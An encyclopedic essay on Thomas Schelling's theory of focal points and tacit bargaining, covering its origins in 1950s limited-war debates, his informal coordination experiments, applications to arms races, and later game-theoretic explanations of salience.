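# Focal points and salience in Schelling's theory of tacit bargaining and limited war

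## Limited war as a problem of coordination

In game theory and the study of bargaining, a focal point is an outcome on which people's expectations of each other converge because something about it stands out. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) introduced the idea in the late 1950s and used it to explain how two states at war, each able to do the other far more harm than it was doing, could settle on limits to the fighting when they could not negotiate them directly. He argued that they bargain through their moves and through what each expects of the other, and that this bargaining succeeds when there is something conspicuous for both sides to agree on.

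From 1948 to 1953 Schelling worked on the Marshall Plan and then on foreign aid in the White House. Most of the work was negotiation, and he later told Aaron Steelman, in the interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005), that those years had turned his attention to bargaining. After moving to Yale, he began to write down his ideas. He first published his theory of limited war in an article, *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957), which became the third chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He returned to the subject in *Arms and Influence* (1966).

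### Why the subject arose in the 1950s

In his encyclopedia article *Limited War*, Robert Osgood observed that most international wars have stopped far short of annihilation, and that the rulers of mid-eighteenth-century Europe fought short wars of maneuver for modest territorial prizes. Those rulers also lacked the means to do much more. In the 1950s a doctrine emerged that governments had to limit wars deliberately, because they were no longer too weak to fight larger ones. Osgood defined a limited war as one fought for ends far short of subduing the enemy completely, with far less than the belligerents' total resources, and leading to a bargained end. The important part for bargaining theory is that both sides refrain from using means, or striking places or targets, that they could. A war can be more limited for one belligerent than for another. Osgood noted that the Korean War was limited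 for the United States and China but close to total for the two Koreas.

The problem first took its modern form in Korea. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Harry Truman sent American troops under the authority of the United Nations. American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence* reports that both UN commander Douglas MacArthur and Curtis LeMay, head of the American bomber force, recommended using atomic weapons against China. Truman refused to widen the war. In his April 11, 1951 address, reprinted by Teaching American History as *Report to the American People on Korea*, he said that "by fighting a limited war in Korea" the country had so far prevented a general one. China also refrained from steps that might have spread the fighting, and Osgood wrote that this mutual restraint contradicted all previous Western expectations.

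The hydrogen bomb made it more dangerous to misjudge the limits of a war. By the mid-1950s both the United States and the Soviet Union had thermonuclear weapons, and the Eisenhower administration, which wanted to avoid another war like Korea, proposed to rely on them. On January 12, 1954, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that "massive retaliatory power" would back up local defenses. In the text that Air & Space Forces Magazine reprints, he said the way to deter aggression was to be able to respond "at places and with means" of one's own choosing. Ten weeks later, Time's *The New Focus* (1954) reported a confused national discussion about what he had meant.

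Critics in the Army, the Navy and the universities objected to relying on the threat of nuclear war to deter small attacks. As Osgood summarized their case, an adversary might well doubt that the United States would start a thermonuclear war over a small attack in a distant place, since the Soviet Union could answer in kind. If the adversary then attacked, Washington would have to choose between giving way and a catastrophe. The critics wanted forces that could fight a local war under restraints on weapons, targets and territory. Stephen Peter Rosen's *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War* traced the concepts to a small group of scholars and analysts, including Osgood and Schelling, who did their most important writing in the mid-1950s. The group's ideas became official policy under President Kennedy in 1961, though whether a limited war could include nuclear weapons remained in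 dispute.

A war stays limited only if both sides observe limits, so having forces suited to a limited war is not enough. There is also no reason to expect the two sides to prefer the same limits. In his speech, Dulles warned that an aggressor "glutted with manpower" might attack, confident that his victims would resist with manpower alone. Restricting the war to infantry would suit the side with more of it, while a side with better bombers would prefer some other restriction, or the freedom to choose. Yet each might accept the other's preferred limit rather than fight with none.

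### Bargaining without talking

Setting limits on the war would be ordinary bargaining if the two sides could negotiate, but Schelling gave several reasons why they often cannot. Communication between enemies becomes difficult once war begins, and neither may trust the other's promises. Each may also fear that willingness to discuss limits will look like eagerness to settle.

One side may not want an understanding about limits in advance. Schelling's example was the American threat to answer a local attack with atomic weapons. The threat was more believable if Americans thought the resulting war could stay limited, and the Soviet leaders knew this. They therefore had a reason to refuse any talks that would make limits easier to find, even though they would badly need those limits if war came. Schelling compared them to a passenger in a small plane who won't discuss with the pilot where to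 meet if they have to bail out, because the pilot will fly more carefully without a plan.

Schelling used the term "tacit bargaining" for bargaining through moves and expectations when communication is missing, incomplete or not trusted. Instead of stating an offer or a concession, as in explicit bargaining, a party may occupy or evacuate territory and leave the other side to interpret the move. The two kinds of bargaining overlap, because governments at war usually say something and their enemies usually discount it.

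To explain how agreement could arise, Schelling began with people who have no quarrel. A man loses his wife in a department store, and they have not arranged where to meet. He cannot simply predict where she will go, because she is trying to go where he will go, which depends on where he thinks she will go, and so on without end. They need a focal point, a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. The lost-and-found counter may be one if the store has only one such counter.

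Schelling had met the problem himself. He told Steelman that on a drive across the United States with two college friends, he dropped one of them at a shop in San Antonio, had to move the car for a policeman, and circled the one-way streets for some time before they found each other. The three decided that they needed a rule for the next city. They thought about it separately for an afternoon, then compared notes at the campfire. All three had picked the main post office. Each had looked for a place that every city has exactly one of, that any policeman could point out and that public transport reaches. The town hall and the main police station also met these criteria, but the post office stood out because each had given his mother a list of cities where he would collect mail, and it would be waiting there.

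The post office caught the travelers' attention because of its salience, or prominence, which depended on who they were and what they shared. Three other travelers might have settled on the town hall, and a stranger with a map of the city but no knowledge of the mail could not have worked out that these three would choose the post office.

### Heads or tails for unequal prizes

Unlike the couple and the campers, who wanted only to meet, adversaries at war also prefer different outcomes. Schelling explained the difference with a story about Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty, who are on separate trains and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, their interests are wholly opposed, and game theorists call this a zero-sum game. If both win whenever they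 pick the same station, and neither cares which, they are playing a coordination game. If they must still pick the same station to win, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty at another, they are playing what Schelling called a mixed-motive game, because they have to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing it. He put wars, strikes and most negotiations in this class.

Schelling's smallest example shows how such a game works. Two players, A and B, each choose heads or tails without communicating. If both choose heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2. If both choose tails, the prizes are reversed. If their choices differ, neither gets anything.

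| | B chooses heads | B chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses heads** | $3, $2 | $0, $0 |
| **A chooses tails** | $0, $0 | $2, $3 |

The standard tool for analyzing a game like this is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. Both choosing heads is an equilibrium. B would prefer that both choose tails, but if A chooses heads, switching to tails would leave B with nothing instead of $2. Both choosing tails is an equilibrium for the same reason, with the roles reversed.

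In a third equilibrium, the players choose at random. If B chooses heads with probability *q*, A expects 3*q* dollars from heads and 2(1 − *q*) dollars from tails. These amounts are equal when *q* = 2/5, so A has no reason to prefer either side when B chooses heads two times in five and tails, the side B prefers, three times in five. By the same calculation, B has no reason to prefer either side when A chooses heads, the side A prefers, with probability 3/5. Neither player can gain by deviating from these probabilities, so the pair is an equilibrium. Game theorists call it mixed and the two equilibria in the table pure.

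Both players do poorly. They both choose heads with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25 and both choose tails with probability 2/5 × 3/5 = 6/25, so they match only 12 times in 25. A's expected winnings are 6/25 × $3 plus 6/25 × $2, or $1.20, and B's are the same. Either player would do better by accepting the agreement that favors the other, which pays $2.

The players would do slightly better if each tossed a fair coin. Schelling pointed out that players who choose at random match half the time and expect $1.25. But this is not an equilibrium. If B tosses a coin, A expects $1.50 from choosing heads and only $1.00 from tails, so A will choose heads. By the same argument, B will choose tails, and if both do this they win nothing. A single coin that both could see would solve the problem by giving them the common signal they lack. If both followed it, they would always match and expect $2.50 each.

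The lack of a focal point can do more harm when the prize is larger. Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, described two players near a valuable asset, each of whom may claim it or defer. In his example, a lone claimant gains 99, two rival claimants lose 1 each, and a player who defers gets nothing. In each of the two pure equilibria, one player claims and the other defers, and Myerson interpreted these as two possible states of ownership. In the mixed equilibrium, each player claims with probability 99/100, so they fight about 98% of the time and each has an expected gain of zero.

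In *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences used a similar game for two countries that dispute a piece of territory and must decide whether to mobilize. Governments presumably do not make this decision at random, and the Academy interpreted the mixed equilibrium to mean that each country is unsure what the other will do and assigns a probability to it. The Academy considered this equilibrium, which carries some chance of war, the more plausible outcome if the countries have no shared principle for deciding which should hold back.

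### The gap in the theory

The theory cannot identify which agreement A and B should make when the game has several equilibria. Myerson set out the usual reason for taking equilibria seriously, which is that any other forecast would defeat itself. If everyone believed it, at least one player would do better by acting differently. This is a strong argument in a game with one equilibrium. In a game with several, it rules out many forecasts but leaves more than one, such as heads for both players and tails for both.

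The prizes cannot break the tie either, because the table stays the same if we swap the players' names and also swap heads and tails. A rule based only on the money would therefore give no reason to choose heads over tails, and would leave the players with the mixed equilibrium and their $1.20.

However, people say "heads or tails" in that order, and heads has a slight conventional priority. This is a payoff-irrelevant cue, a detail that changes no one's rewards but may guide choice. Most of the people on whom Schelling tried the game chose heads, including most of those in B's position. They acted out of self-interest, not generosity, because a player in B's position who expects A to choose heads gets $2 by choosing heads and nothing by choosing tails. The focal point therefore makes agreement possible and also decides which player gains more, regardless of merit or need.

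Limited war has the same structure if heads and tails stand for two possible limits, each better for one side, and the empty cells stand for a war in which no limit holds. The comparison is imperfect because belligerents have more than two options and seldom know how the enemy values them. They also move in turn and can watch each other, which should make coordination easier than it is for two people who each write down one word. Schelling agreed that limited war is a process of maneuver, in which a move that requires sacrifice can show what a government cares about better than a statement can. But moves also change the situation permanently, and he doubted that adversaries who had broken one limit could count on finding another in time.

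The larger difficulty is that the payoffs do not identify the focal point. Finding it requires knowing what the players will notice and what they will expect each other to notice. Schelling wrote, in a remark that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences quotes, that one could no more deduce, without evidence, which understandings adversaries will perceive than prove "that a particular joke is bound to be funny".

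## Schelling's argument that limits must differ in kind

Even if nobody can deduce which outcome people will find conspicuous, we can still ask them. In the third chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling reported how what he called an unscientific sample answered seventeen short problems. He used the answers to argue about bargaining in general, and then extended the argument to war, where he concluded that a tacit agreement needs terms that differ in kind from the alternatives. The answers support some steps of this argument much better than others.

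### Grand Central Station at noon

In nine of the problems, the players had identical interests and won if their answers matched. In one, they had to meet somebody in New York City without being told where. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon when they also had to guess the hour. Schelling allowed that the choice of station might reflect the fact that he had found his respondents in New Haven, Connecticut.

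People also did surprisingly well when the number of possible answers was unlimited. Forty-one people each had to name a sum of money, which they would receive if they all named the same one. Twelve wrote $1,000,000, and only three wrote a figure that was not a power of ten.

A meeting place must be unique as well as prominent. In one problem, two parachutists land in the same area, each with a map, and must find each other without communicating. When the map showed one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and four chose crossroads, each a different one. When it showed many houses and one crossroads, most people chose the crossroads. A house may be more prominent than a crossroads, but if there are three similar houses, the parachutists have only a one in three chance of picking the same one, and anyone who sees this will look for something else. For the same reason, the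 lost-and-found counter had to be the only one in the store.

Schelling could not always predict the answers to his own problems. In one, voters see the results of a first ballot and win if they vote for whoever gets a majority on the second. When Robinson led Jones by 29 votes to 28, 20 of 22 people voted for Robinson. Schelling then wrote a version in which the two had tied, intending to show how hard it is to coordinate without a leader. Sixteen of 18 people voted for Jones, apparently because he came earlier in the list. They had found a cue that Schelling had overlooked, which suggests that people can coordinate well even when the result is hard to forecast.

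### When coordination favors one side

In the other eight problems, including heads or tails for unequal prizes, the players had different preferences. The table lists the results. The last column, which is not Schelling's, gives the chance that randomly matched players would all choose the most common answer, calculated by multiplying the proportions he reported.

| Problem | Commonest answer | Who gave it | Chance that all players give it |
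|---|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails for unequal prizes | Heads | 16 of 22 A's, 15 of 22 B's | 50% |
| Three players write A, B and C in the same order; earlier letters pay more | ABC | 9 of 12 A's, 10 of 12 B's, 14 of 16 C's | 55% |
| One of two sheets has an X; players may change their own sheets, and exactly one must end with an X | Change nothing | 18 of 22 with the X, 14 of 19 without | 60% |
| Two players claim shares of $100 | $50 | 36 of 40 | 81% |
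| Two players pick one of five letters after one has proposed R | R | 5 of 8 proposers, 8 of 9 others | 56% |
| Two commanders each draw a line on a map | The river | 14 of 22 at X, 14 of 23 at Y (as printed) | About 40% |
| Two taxpayers with incomes of $100 and $150 share a $25 tax | $10 and $15 | 7 of 10 with $100, 5 of 6 with $150 | 58% |
| The owner and the finder of $16 make claims after a mediator's proposal | $11 and $5 | 8 of 8 owners, 7 of 7 finders | 100% |

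If three people each wrote the letters A, B and C in random order, their lists would all match once in 36 tries. Three people from this sample would all choose alphabetical order more than half the time, although it pays the first player $3 and the third only $1. In the game with five letters, the players who had not proposed R would get $2 from it and $5 from another letter. Eight of the nine still chose R, because it was the first player's proposal and the only one that both players had heard.

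The results for heads or tails were less impressive. Players would win 58% of the time, counting matches on tails as well as heads, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins. The average A would expect $1.66 and the average B $1.25, which is about what either would expect from coin tossing, so in this sample the slight priority of heads benefited only the A's.

A mediator's proposal had the strongest effect. In this problem, A loses $16 and B finds it. A offers a $2 reward, B demands half, and they must write down their claims without further discussion. A respected mediator then suggests to each that the owner take two-thirds and the finder one-third, rounded to $11 and $5, and leaves without waiting for a reply. All 15 people wrote the rounded figures. The mediator could not enforce his proposal, but he had supplied a specific number in a case where, as Schelling pointed out, equal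 shares were not quite obvious because an owner and a finder do not have equal claims.

Schelling argues that the disadvantaged player goes along because a choice on which the players cannot coordinate is not really available to them. In one version of the parachute problem, A knows where B is, but B doesn't know where A is. Most people in B's position stayed where they were, and almost all in A's position walked the whole way. Sometimes the only agreement the players can find leaves both worse off than if they could talk. If the parachutists land close together but far from the only house on the map, each makes a long walk that they could have avoided by talking briefly.

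### The river and the tax

In the problem closest to war, two commanders are at points X and Y on a map. Each wants as much territory as he can get, but neither wants a clash. They separately order their troops to take up a line, and they avoid a fight only if the two lines coincide or very nearly coincide. If the areas they try to occupy overlap, the troops fight. Under the problem's rules, an appreciable gap between the areas is unstable and also makes a clash inevitable.

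Most commanders drew their line exactly along the river, but the printed figures are slightly inconsistent. Fourteen of 22 at X and 14 of 23 at Y leave 17 people who drew another line, whereas Schelling wrote that there were 15, and that of the 8 × 7 possible pairs among them one matched and 55 did not. That implies seven people at Y avoided the river, so the true count there was probably 14 of 21 or 16 of 23. On any of these counts, between 39% and 44% of random pairs would both choose the river. The river was clearly the best choice, because a commander who chose another line had almost no chance of avoiding a fight, but more than half the pairs would still have fought.

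The river was easier to agree on than a road because there was only one river, even though the larger number of roads might have seemed to offer a fairer choice of boundary. A commander who decided to use a road would still have had to guess which one. Schelling similarly argues that in war, having more reasonable limits to choose from makes agreement harder.

A focal point can also vanish when people have more to consider, as in the tax problem. A and B have incomes of $100 and $150 a year and must together pay $25 in tax. Each writes down the share he proposes to pay. If the two shares total $25 or more, each pays what he wrote. If they total less, each pays the full $25.

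In money terms, this is the same problem as dividing $100, but with a smaller sum. It is as if each player had already paid $25 and they would get $25 back between them if they agreed on how to divide it. Nine in ten people had claimed half of the $100, which would correspond here to a tax of $12.50 each, but most people proposed $10 for A and $15 for B, in proportion to their incomes. The incomes did not affect the payoffs, but including them in the problem suggested that they mattered. A tax that took a larger fraction of the higher income would also have been defensible. Schelling argues that people did not choose one because there are many such taxes, none of them obvious, and only one proportional tax.

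He then added information about family size, spending habits and other matters. Most people at both income levels now proposed to pay half. In Schelling's terms, "noise" had drowned out the refined signal for a proportional split, and only the cruder signal for equality came through. He gave no counts for this version, and only 16 people had answered the original, so the comparison is weak evidence. He drew the tactical lesson that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can find several definitions for every term and bring in more data until it is no longer obvious.

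### "If not here, where?"

Schelling thought focal points matter even in ordinary negotiation, where people can talk and do not have to guess. He wrote that a car salesman whose lowest price is $2,507.63 is practically asking the customer to knock off the $7.63. Governments considered many formulas for their contributions to a postwar relief agency and ended with 1% of gross national product. Oil royalties in the Middle East quickly converged on equal shares. These examples show that simple numbers are common in settlements, but not why. Governments may have chosen the 1% formula, for instance, because the United States preferred it and was influential.

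Schelling begins with the range of outcomes that both parties prefer to no agreement. At any point in that range, at least one of them would concede more if it had to, and the other often knows this. A party therefore cannot hold its ground just by saying that it wants to. It will hold if it expects the other to stop pressing, and the other will stop pressing if it expects the first to hold. The couple in the department store faced the same regress of expectations, except that these parties can talk.

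Schelling proposed that the regress ends at an outcome with some quality that sets it apart from its neighbors, such as simplicity, precedent or uniqueness. A party that stops there can answer a demand for more by asking, "If not here, where?", while a party that stops anywhere else can't explain why it stopped there and not a little further on.

Schelling's example was a negotiator who has been demanding 60% and comes down. He can dig in at 50%, but if he goes to 49%, the other side will assume that he is going to keep sliding. The one-point difference is trivial as money, but it changes what the opponent should infer. To use invented numbers, suppose the opponent believes that, of 101 negotiators who start at 60%, 41 have decided to go no lower than 50%. Each of the other 60 would stop at a different whole number from 60 down to 0, leaving out 50. When a negotiator reaches 50%, the opponent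 can rule out the 10 who would have stopped earlier. Of the 91 who remain, 41 would stop at 50%, so the chance that he will stop there is 45%. If he then goes to 49%, only 50 remain and one of them would stop there, so the chance that he will hold falls to 2%. An opponent who believes this will keep pressing, and a negotiator who expects the pressure has less reason to resist it.

Troops who have retreated to a river are in the same position as the negotiator at 50%. They can expect the enemy to expect them to make a stand there, and if they give up the river, they may have no similar place to fall back to. The attacker can also stop at the river without seeming to want everything. In Myerson's summary, pushing beyond it could raise expectations of insatiable demands.

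None of the seventeen problems tested this part of the argument. Everyone answered once, so nobody saw an opponent come down from 60 to 50 or found out what happened at 49. The answers show that people who cannot talk often choose the same point, and Schelling extended this finding to explicit bargaining by analogy. An equal division might prevail in open negotiation because it seems fair or because it reflects equal bargaining strength. But people also choose it when they cannot argue about fairness or test their strength, so it must have some power to coordinate them as well. This is a reasonable argument that focal points influence explicit bargaining, but it leaves open how much of any real settlement they explain. Schelling also accepted that the focal points might be different once people could speak.

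The 50% example also clarifies what "different in kind" means. Fifty is a number on a scale, like 49, but it is the only number on the scale that divides the total equally. A limit expressed as a quantity can therefore differ in kind if the quantity is special enough, as zero usually is.

### From bargaining to war

Schelling concluded that in limited war, terms reached tacitly or through haphazard negotiation must differ from the alternatives in quality and "cannot simply be a matter of degree". He also concluded that the parties must be ready to accept whatever terms the situation makes available, even if those terms favor the enemy or inconvenience everyone.

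Schelling's main illustration was poison gas. Two enemies might agree to use gas only against soldiers, only in defense, only in projectiles or only after a warning. Some of these rules might make sense, and some might be fairer than a complete ban. But a government proposing one through its conduct would have to hope that the enemy guessed the rule, and a wrong guess might ruin the chance of any limit. "No gas" requires no such guess. Schelling made the same argument about atomic weapons in Korea and about sending equipment but no troops to the French in Indochina.

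The place where a government retaliates therefore matters as well as the force it uses. A local attack defines a place that the defender can accept as the boundary of the war. Dulles had proposed that the United States choose the place and method of retaliation itself. Schelling objected that the country it struck would then have difficulty seeing what new limits the United States had in mind, and so could hardly respect them in its reply.

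Schelling doubted that enemies could replace a broken limit in time, because few lines stand out enough to serve as limits. Belligerents who cross one may therefore be unable to stop a little beyond it. The next may be far off, and the war may pass it before both sides recognize it. A government that understands this has a reason to accept a limited defeat rather than break the limit.

Schelling (1966), in *Arms and Influence*, explained in more detail how a limit becomes visible through conduct alone. Suppose an officer puts a pin in a map wherever the enemy has dropped a bomb. If all the pins are on one side of a river, he will see the limit. If the enemy has kept to an irregular line of its own that is not on his map, he will see only a puzzling pattern. Even an arbitrary line can work if it is on everyone's map, as parallels of latitude are.

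All-or-none limits also hold up better over time. Doing something unprecedented takes argument and a willingness to upset expectations, but doing it again is easier. If an outside power has sent two divisions into a war, its enemy is unlikely to think that sending a third would require a major new decision, or to treat the third's arrival as a reason to widen the war. But the enemy can recognize a policy of sending none and, as the months pass, come to rely on it.

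Schelling added that each side must be able to enforce the limit on its own forces, and a pilot can recognize a shoreline more easily than an invented line on a chart. The other side must also be able to notice a violation. It also helps if the limit existed before the war, because then both sides can accept it without either having to propose it. He used this to explain why enemies in the Second World War followed the Geneva rules on prisoners to the extent that they did. They had little trust and no time to negotiate, but one detailed text was already available. If there had been several reasonable texts, they might not have agreed on any of them.

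Schelling claimed that tacit agreement *requires* a limit of kind, but these arguments explain only why such a limit should be easier to find and keep than a limit of degree. Testing his stronger claim would require studying wars in which the two sides tried to keep to a certain amount of something, and he mainly discussed simple limits that had already held. He wrote in the preface to *Arms and Influence* that he usually offered historical examples as illustration, not as evidence.

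In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling claimed that his analysis gave a better understanding of where to look for the terms of a tacit agreement. He wrote that it gave no strong new sense of how likely enemies were to reach one. On that question, he found the bare facts that the Korean War had stayed limited and that the armies of the Second World War had not used gas more persuasive than all his reasoning.

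### Bargaining over armaments

In the last chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling applied the idea of tacit bargaining to the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each planned its forces partly by estimating the other's, so each could influence the other's plans through what it built or seemed about to build. Schelling thought an exchange of budget increases in the summer of 1961 looked like a negotiation carried on without direct talks. President Kennedy raised the American defense budget in response to Soviet pressure on Berlin. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promptly announced increases of his own and could not or would not say what the money was for.

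Schelling had an older precedent in Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy in 1912 and wanted to discourage Germany from building more battleships. Churchill told Parliament that Britain would keep a 60% lead over Germany's declared program and would build two ships for every one Germany added to it. He was threatening to respond to a weapons program as governments more often threaten to respond to an invasion. Schelling claimed only that Britain lost nothing by trying.

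Schelling's clearest example of success in his own time was an all-or-none limit. In the early 1960s, American officials let it be known that they did not intend to put nuclear weapons in orbit and would react strongly if the Soviet Union did. In 1963 the two governments sponsored a United Nations resolution against such weapons, which Schelling thought merely acknowledged an understanding they had already reached. He was more tentative about defenses against ballistic missiles. Soviet leaders had boasted of solving the technical problems but later said less about them, perhaps because they had noticed that a large Soviet program would provoke an American one.

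An understanding about the number of missiles and bombers was harder to find. The American government did not announce that it would add a set number of missiles for each one the Soviet Union added, and Schelling described any bargaining over force levels as inarticulate and probably only half conscious. He also gave reasons to doubt that either side calculated its responses carefully. Governments imitated each other's weapons on a hunch, the armed services cited foreign programs in their own budget disputes, and everyone worked from poor information. In the late 1950s, Americans had built more missiles because they believed the Soviet Union was ahead, but this "missile gap" soon disappeared.

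Numbers of missiles also make poor focal points, since nothing distinguishes the thousandth missile from the next. Equality is the obvious exception. Schelling cited the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who had found that in nine arms races out of ten the challenger's slogan was either parity or superiority. But Schelling observed that military strength can be measured in many ways, so a weaker power might claim parity on some measures, and two governments that both wanted equality could still disagree about what to count.

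Huntington's history does include a ratio that held. France and England competed at sea on and off for twenty-five years, until France stopped challenging England's three-to-two lead in the mid-1860s. The ratio may have held partly because it was a simple fraction that both sides could easily recognize. But England had also shown that it was able and willing to keep building, which could have discouraged France at almost any ratio.

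## Later theories of why focal points work

Schelling did not work out in detail how people reason their way to a focal point, and philosophers and economists have since suggested several explanations. These mostly give the same answer in easy cases, such as a map with one house and many crossroads. They differ on what people do when several options are famous or when the players notice different things, both of which are likely in war.

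### Precedent

The philosopher David Lewis took up the problem in *Convention* (1969), a book about how practices such as driving on the right persist without explicit agreement. As Sugden recounts in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, Lewis suggested that people may tend to choose whatever stands out "as a last resort", when they have no stronger reason to choose anything. A person without this tendency may still expect others to have it, or expect them to expect it, and so make the same choice. Lewis did not try to show that the tendency is rational, but it is rational to respond to it, and this gives the chain of expectations a beginning. Schelling had gone further, arguing that players *should* use salient details because a theory of rational play ought to do at least as well as people do without one.

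Lewis treated precedent as a kind of salience, in which an option stands out because people chose it last time. His example was Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to end without warning after three minutes. If both people called back, they would presumably get a busy signal, and if both waited, the call would not resume. By custom, the original caller called back, and two residents who had never discussed this could rely on it because each had seen it work.

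No two situations are quite alike, however, so people who follow a precedent must see the new case as similar to the old one. Lewis accepted that there are always innumerable possible analogies, and that precedent helps only because people mostly notice the same few. In war, the two sides may notice different ones. If two armies stopped at a river that was also a provincial boundary, one may remember the river and the other the boundary. In the next war, the river and the boundary may lie far apart, and the armies may then expect to stop at different lines.

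### What the players notice

The economist Michael Bacharach's variable frame theory starts from the fact that people can only choose among options they have some way of describing. A player's frame is the set of features by which she sorts the objects in front of her. Bacharach and Stahl (1997), in *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory*, illustrate the theory with a row of wine bottles, identical except that one has a different shape. Two players win if they choose the same bottle. With ten bottles, players who both notice the shapes are certain to match if they both choose the odd bottle. They match one time in nine if each picks at random from the other nine, and one time in ten if each picks at random from all ten. Each of these is an equilibrium, and the theory assumes that players will choose the one that is best for both, which here is the odd bottle.

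If every bottle has its own color, "the green bottle" and "the red bottle" each describe exactly one object, so ten more equilibria offer a certain match. Bacharach ruled these out by a principle of symmetry. Nothing makes green a better choice than red, so neither player can expect the other to choose it. Only the odd shape is still special. This makes Schelling's distinction between kind and degree more exact, because a focal point has to be unique in a way that the other options are not. There is only one 37 on a scale, but the same is true of every other number, so that doesn't help anyone choose 37 over 38.

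Frames differ between people, and a player who has not noticed a feature cannot expect her partner to use it. A player who has noticed a subtle feature must judge how likely her partner is to have noticed it too. In *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points*, Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997) found experimental support for the idea that players weigh this likelihood against the advantage of choosing from a smaller class of objects. Suppose every commander sees two rivers on the map and 40% also notice a single parish boundary. Two commanders who each pick a river at random will match half the time. A commander who picks the parish boundary will match at most 40% of the time, even though there is only one. Similarly, a legal distinction familiar to one government's lawyers may make a poor limit in war because the other government may not have noticed it.

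### Instinct or a shared rule

Variable frame theory assumes very capable players. Level-k theory, called cognitive hierarchy theory in some versions, assumes that people think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player ignores the other player and picks whatever comes to mind, or picks at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player replies to the lower levels, and so on. In Bacharach and Stahl's version, a level-0 player picks at random among the descriptions she notices rather than among the objects. If nine of ten bottles have the same shape and she notices only shape, she takes the odd one half the time and each of the others one time in eighteen. A level-1 player who notices the shapes will therefore take the odd one every time. A weak bias at level 0 is thus enough to produce strong agreement at higher levels.

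Bacharach and Sugden also developed the theory of team reasoning, in which a player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other will do?" She looks for a rule that would benefit both players if both followed it, such as "choose the odd one out", and then does her part. This avoids the regress, but it departs from the usual assumption in economics that each person chooses the best reply to what she expects others to do. Enemies could in principle reason this way without goodwill, since the rule only has to leave each side better off than a failure to agree. It is less clear how they would choose between two such rules that favor different sides. In heads or tails for unequal prizes, "both choose heads" and "both choose tails" would each work as a rule for the team, and the players would still need the conventional priority of heads to decide between them.

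The two theories often predict the same choice. *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) tested them with a game in which their predictions differ. Each of two players names a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both players win that amount, and if not, both lose the larger of the two numbers. The players do best as a team if both name 10. A player who expects the other to choose at random should name 2 or 3, because either loses 5.2 on average, whereas 10 loses 8. The most common behavior fitted team reasoning.

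Team reasoning and level-k theory also make different predictions if level-0 players pick what is famous instead of picking at random. Gneezy and Rottenstreich, in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, asked pairs of students to match on one of three names. When the names were Tianjin and two obscure presidents, Franklin Pierce and James Buchanan, 64% chose Tianjin. Team reasoning predicts the same choice when the presidents are Abraham Lincoln and George Washington, because Tianjin is still the odd one out. Level-k theory predicts that people will choose a president, and most did, with only 22% choosing Tianjin.

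*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments, one strongly supporting team reasoning and the other supporting cognitive hierarchy theory, so there may be no single correct explanation. For limited war, the difference between the theories matters most when governments could settle on either a famous line or one that is merely distinct. If they reason as a team, they should be able to use an obscure limit as long as it is the only one of its kind. If they respond to what they think will come to the other's mind, they will be drawn to famous lines even when there are too many to coordinate on.

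### A line with twenty stopping places

In a simple model of how much a distinct place can help, two players each choose one of *N* places along a line, without communicating, and succeed only if they choose the same one. If nothing distinguishes the places, each player chooses at random and they match with probability 1/*N*, which is 5% for 20 places.

Suppose one place is distinct and each player chooses it with probability *p*, or otherwise picks at random among the rest. They can match in two ways. Both may choose the distinct place, which happens with probability *p*². Or both may avoid it, with probability (1 − *p*)², and then happen to pick the same one of the other *N* − 1 places. The total is

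*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/(*N* − 1).

If *p* is 0.64, the proportion that chose Tianjin among the obscure names, and *N* is 20, the chance of a match is 0.410 + 0.007, or about 42%. The 64% is only illustrative here because it came from a game with three options. The true figure for a border or a class of weapons could be far higher or lower.

Nearly all of the 42% comes from *p*², which does not depend on *N*. With 1,000 places, the players would still match 41% of the time, compared with 0.1% if no place were distinct. A distinct place therefore helps most on a finely divided scale, where Schelling thought limits of degree would fail.

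Level-k theory could explain a figure like 0.64. Suppose 40% of players act on instinct and choose the distinct place only 10% of the time, about twice as often as any other. The remaining 60% anticipate this slight bias and always choose the distinct place. Then *p* is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. They are right to do so, because choosing the distinct place gives a 64% chance of a match, against about 2% for any other place.

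The result changes quickly when several places are equally prominent. If *m* places share the probability *p* equally, the chance of a match becomes *p*²/*m* + (1 − *p*)²/(*N* − *m*).

| Prominent places among 20 | Chance of a match if *p* = 0.64 |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 9% |

A second prominent place halves the players' chance of success, and with five they do little better than if there were none.

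The model is stricter than most wars because players get one attempt and a near miss counts as a complete failure, whereas armies that stop a mile apart may be able to tolerate the gap. The model also leaves out conflict of interest. If each side prefers a different prominent place and goes to it, their choices will never match.

### Other reasons for simple limits

Limits on kind rather than quantity have practical advantages even if neither side has to guess what the other is thinking. Schelling noted that one is that violations are easier to see. An army can tell that the enemy has used gas more easily than that it has used 5% more gas than last month. If this were the main reason limits are simple, limits on quantity should hold whenever both sides can count the quantity, and better surveillance should produce more of them. Schelling's theory predicts that they would remain rare, because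 even if both governments could count every bomber that crosses a border, they would still have to settle on thirty rather than thirty-five.

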